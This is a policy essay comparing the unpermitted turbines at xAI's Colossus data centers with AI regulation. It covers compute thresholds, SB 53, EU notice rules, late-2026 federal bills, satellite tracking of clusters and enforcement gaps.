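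If a developer with 100,000 H100s waited until it had crossed the threshold and then used the full two weeks, it would have trained for about 17 days by the deadline. In that time it would have performed 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly six times the threshold. With the same delay, a developer using all of Colossus 2 could perform more than 70 times the threshold number of operations.

The EU's wording prevents most of this if developers follow it. A company that plans a month-long run on 100,000 chips knows before it starts that it will pass 10²⁵ operations, so its two weeks should end around the middle of the run at the latest. But on a cluster the size of Colossus 2, a developer could decide on a run and complete it at 10²⁶ operations within those two weeks. The notice period was generous for the clusters of 2024 and is already long compared with the time the largest ones need for such a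 run. This matters more if the developer starts using the model internally straight away than if it first tests the model for months.

### Duties on the cluster's owner and on the developer

The 2023 order placed duties on both companies that held clusters and companies that developed models. SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to the developer. At Colossus 1, xAI owns the chips but Anthropic uses them, so Anthropic must comply with both laws for any Claude model it trains there. xAI has duties under these laws as the developer of Grok, but not for renting out the machines.

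If both cluster owners and developers reported, a regulator could compare their reports. If a cluster's owner reported capacity for ten large training runs a year and its tenants reported two, the regulator could ask how the rest was used, which might well be for serving users. If only developers reported, the regulator would have no independent total to check their reports against.

California nearly regulated owners as well. SB 1047, an earlier bill, would have required operators of clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second to identify customers who might be training very large models and to be able to shut down the machines those customers used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, 27 days after Colossus 1's announced completion.

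A clear advantage of regulating the developer is that the rules can apply wherever it trains its models. xAI put the Southaven turbines under a different air regulator by building them a short distance over a state line. That would not avoid the EU's rules, which apply to models sold in Europe regardless of where they were trained. SB 53's threshold also doesn't depend on where the chips are. A developer could avoid the EU's rules by keeping a model off the European market, but it would lose customers.

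### The bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for the newsletter Transformer, lists three serious proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, organize testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require before a model is released.

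| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests the models | Start-up time in Transformer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | Not given |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before release | Independent organizations | Not given |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government safety standards, with power to block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Emergency halts almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

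As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills regulate models and developers, not the construction of clusters. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating clusters, because it would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input, so CAISI could perhaps cap how much of a new cluster a developer used for training, but it couldn't stop anyone from building the cluster.

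Most of the bill would take effect eighteen months after it became law. That is more than four times as long as xAI took to go from the first site work to 100,000 chips at Colossus 1, and more than twice as long as it took to open the first part of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt in at most 15.5 months, so a company that cleared land on the day the bill became law could have a site of that size running before most of the law applied. If the new Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by the start of 2028, two and a half times Epoch's latest figure for Colossus 2.

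SB 53 took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it, less time than xAI took to build Colossus 1. California could move that quickly partly because it left companies to write their own safety frameworks. But putting federal evaluators inside AI companies requires hiring them first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different proposal for federal testing, wrote that such a requirement has force only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The institute also counted only about five frontier developers, far fewer than the pollution sources a state air agency oversees, which is a reason to think a modest staff could do the job.

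The emergency power would have to fill the gap. Rep. Sara Jacobs described it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But for the first 18 months, the Commerce secretary might have no evaluators inside the companies to warn of such a danger. The secretary would then depend largely on what developers disclosed, much as Mississippi depended on xAI's consultant.

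The federal government has meanwhile been controlling releases without any of these laws. In August 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House task force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Informal control can work faster than any of the bills, but it is hard for outsiders to contest. Mississippi's four-day letter was also fast because it was informal, and it was hard to contest because neither the public nor a competitor knew what standard the agency had applied.

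### What satellites can detect

Regulators can learn about AI clusters without relying on the owners, because satellite images show cooling equipment, substations and turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses Colossus 1 as one of its two case studies. Its author, who also worked on Epoch AI's satellite project, finds that images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better are enough to identify most of this equipment, but counting the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires a resolution finer than 30 centimeters.

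Images can show that a company's announcement is wrong. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have gone up only around August. Epoch AI used the same kind of evidence to check Musk's gigawatt claim.

The federation's study of Colossus 1 shows that images can help estimate a substation's capacity but can mislead about how much power is available. MLGW had published the capacities of two substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third was about as large as the second, so the study inferred that it added another 150 megawatts, which matches what MLGW planned to deliver. But most or all of that power was still unavailable in August 2026, which the substation's size could not show.

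The study misstates the turbines' legal status. Shelby County issued no turbine permit before July 2025, but the study states that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that the 35 visible in April 2025 broke that limit. The study also correctly counts 12 turbines in an image of the Memphis site from 19 October 2025, and concludes that xAI had changed its behavior and was complying. By the end of that month, however, 18 turbines without air permits were standing in Southaven. An analyst looking only at Memphis could not see that the company was doing the same thing in Southaven.

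Satellite images can give months of warning if someone checks them. Epoch AI's record shows cleared land at Colossus 2 on 28 February 2025, 233 days before the first chips were running. The next dated entry is from 8 September, 192 days later. All of Colossus 1 could have been built in that gap with two months to spare. SemiAnalysis counted chillers at the site in August, so images were available during the gap. A recent high-resolution image costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, which is a real constraint for a research group but trivial for a government.

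Finding a site nobody has mentioned is harder. According to the federation's study, analysts are unlikely to be able to reliably identify unknown data centers, because large industrial buildings look alike. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, and the building that houses xAI's second cluster started as one. Its chillers showed that it was becoming a data center, but by August it was only about two months from opening.

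Coverage has improved quickly. Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025 with 13 US sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. The database now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. It opened 14 months after Colossus 1, so Epoch AI could reconstruct that build only from older images.

Satellite images don't show what the chips are computing. Training a new model and answering users' questions need the same cooling towers. Epoch AI's capacity estimate for Colossus 1 is the same for November 2025 as for May 2026, although xAI stopped using the site to train Grok and Anthropic took it over. Newer thermal satellites, such as HotSat-2 (launched in March 2026), can measure heat at 3.5-meter resolution and might show whether a hall is busy, but they could not show which company's model was running in it.

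A power meter might reveal more, because training causes distinctive swings in demand. But the batteries at both Colossus sites would probably hide those swings from anyone watching the grid connection.

A regulator can use an estimate of a site's computing capacity to calculate the shortest time the site would need to train a large model. If the estimate for a site like the early Colossus 1 could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations would become a range of 21 to 41 days. This could help the regulator decide which owners to question and how often, but it would still need records or inspectors to learn whether a run had taken place.

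### From air permits to AI rules

The worrying interpretation of the Colossus case is that a rich developer can finish a cluster before any regulator decides whether to allow it. Both of xAI's clusters were running before an agency had issued a permit for their turbines, and after opposition in Memphis the company put its next power plant in a state that accepted its terms within days. Other AI developers and the US military then came to depend on the clusters' computing power, which made the turbines harder to switch off. An agency overseeing AI could face the same problem if it first learned of a dangerous training run from a press release.

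One proposal in Congress is aimed at the last of these problems. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The requirement makes sense because a system that nobody can stop would be a serious danger. At Southaven, though, xAI could always have turned the turbines off. The difficulty was that Mississippi didn't want to order it to, and a court had to weigh the harm a shutdown would do to everyone who used the power.

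AI oversight would probably start from a stronger position. The Memphis project was public from June 2024, three months before the cluster was complete. xAI kept quiet about its turbines, but the company that made its chips had to know about an order for 100,000 of them. Nvidia supplies most of the chips outside Google and Amazon, which design their own, so a regulator could learn about a planned cluster from a few companies' order books before construction began.

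Suppliers' records also have limits. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at congressional hearings in December 2026 that he had been unaware that the company's chips were being diverted to China through a customer, Megaspeed. Tracking chips after a sale is harder than counting them at the factory, though a cluster in Tennessee that needs a gigawatt of power is much easier to find than chips resold abroad.

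Regulators can also intervene more easily after an AI cluster is built than after a power plant is built. Turbines pollute from the day they start, and adding catalysts later is slow and expensive. A model does most of its good or harm after its developer puts it to use, and the developer can hold back a release without rebuilding anything. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, xAI could complete a cluster of any size but would still need approval to release what it trained there. This is the best argument against drawing strong conclusions about AI oversight from the turbine case. The argument is weaker for models that a company uses internally, because they could cause harm before any release.

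The case also does not show that xAI would evade AI rules. The company asked Mississippi before it built, two regulators told it that it did not need a permit, and no court has yet found that it broke the law. Its record on AI rules is mixed. On 26 August 2024, the day the Southern Environmental Law Center sent Shelby County its first complaint about the turbines, Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Endorsing a bill requires little sacrifice, so both facts are little evidence of how the company would behave if a rule delayed a model by several months.

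Agencies in two states accepted that a power plant was "mobile", and Mississippi's did so without asking how large the plant would be. Companies could make similar arguments about the categories in AI rules. Colossus 1 was above or below the 2023 threshold depending on the number format used, and a developer that built a model on an earlier one could dispute how much computing went into the new model. An agency that lacked the staff or the wish to challenge a company's classification would probably accept it.

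California's law depends on the state being able to check companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Mississippi's exemption letter shows how such a bargain fails when the government checks a company's claims after making its decision. Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

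SB 53's penalties are also small, at up to $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic pays SpaceX for about 35 minutes of computing. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The biggest difference may be who can enforce the rules. Residents, environmental groups and reporters found most of the turbines, and the Clean Air Act let the NAACP sue over them. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the state's public records law does not cover the incident reports that companies file. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would give those people a reason to investigate, but only after they had been harmed. Until then, outsiders would have no visible evidence like the turbines photographed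 from the air in Memphis. SB 53 does protect employees who report catastrophic risks, and they are among the few people who know what a company's cluster is training.
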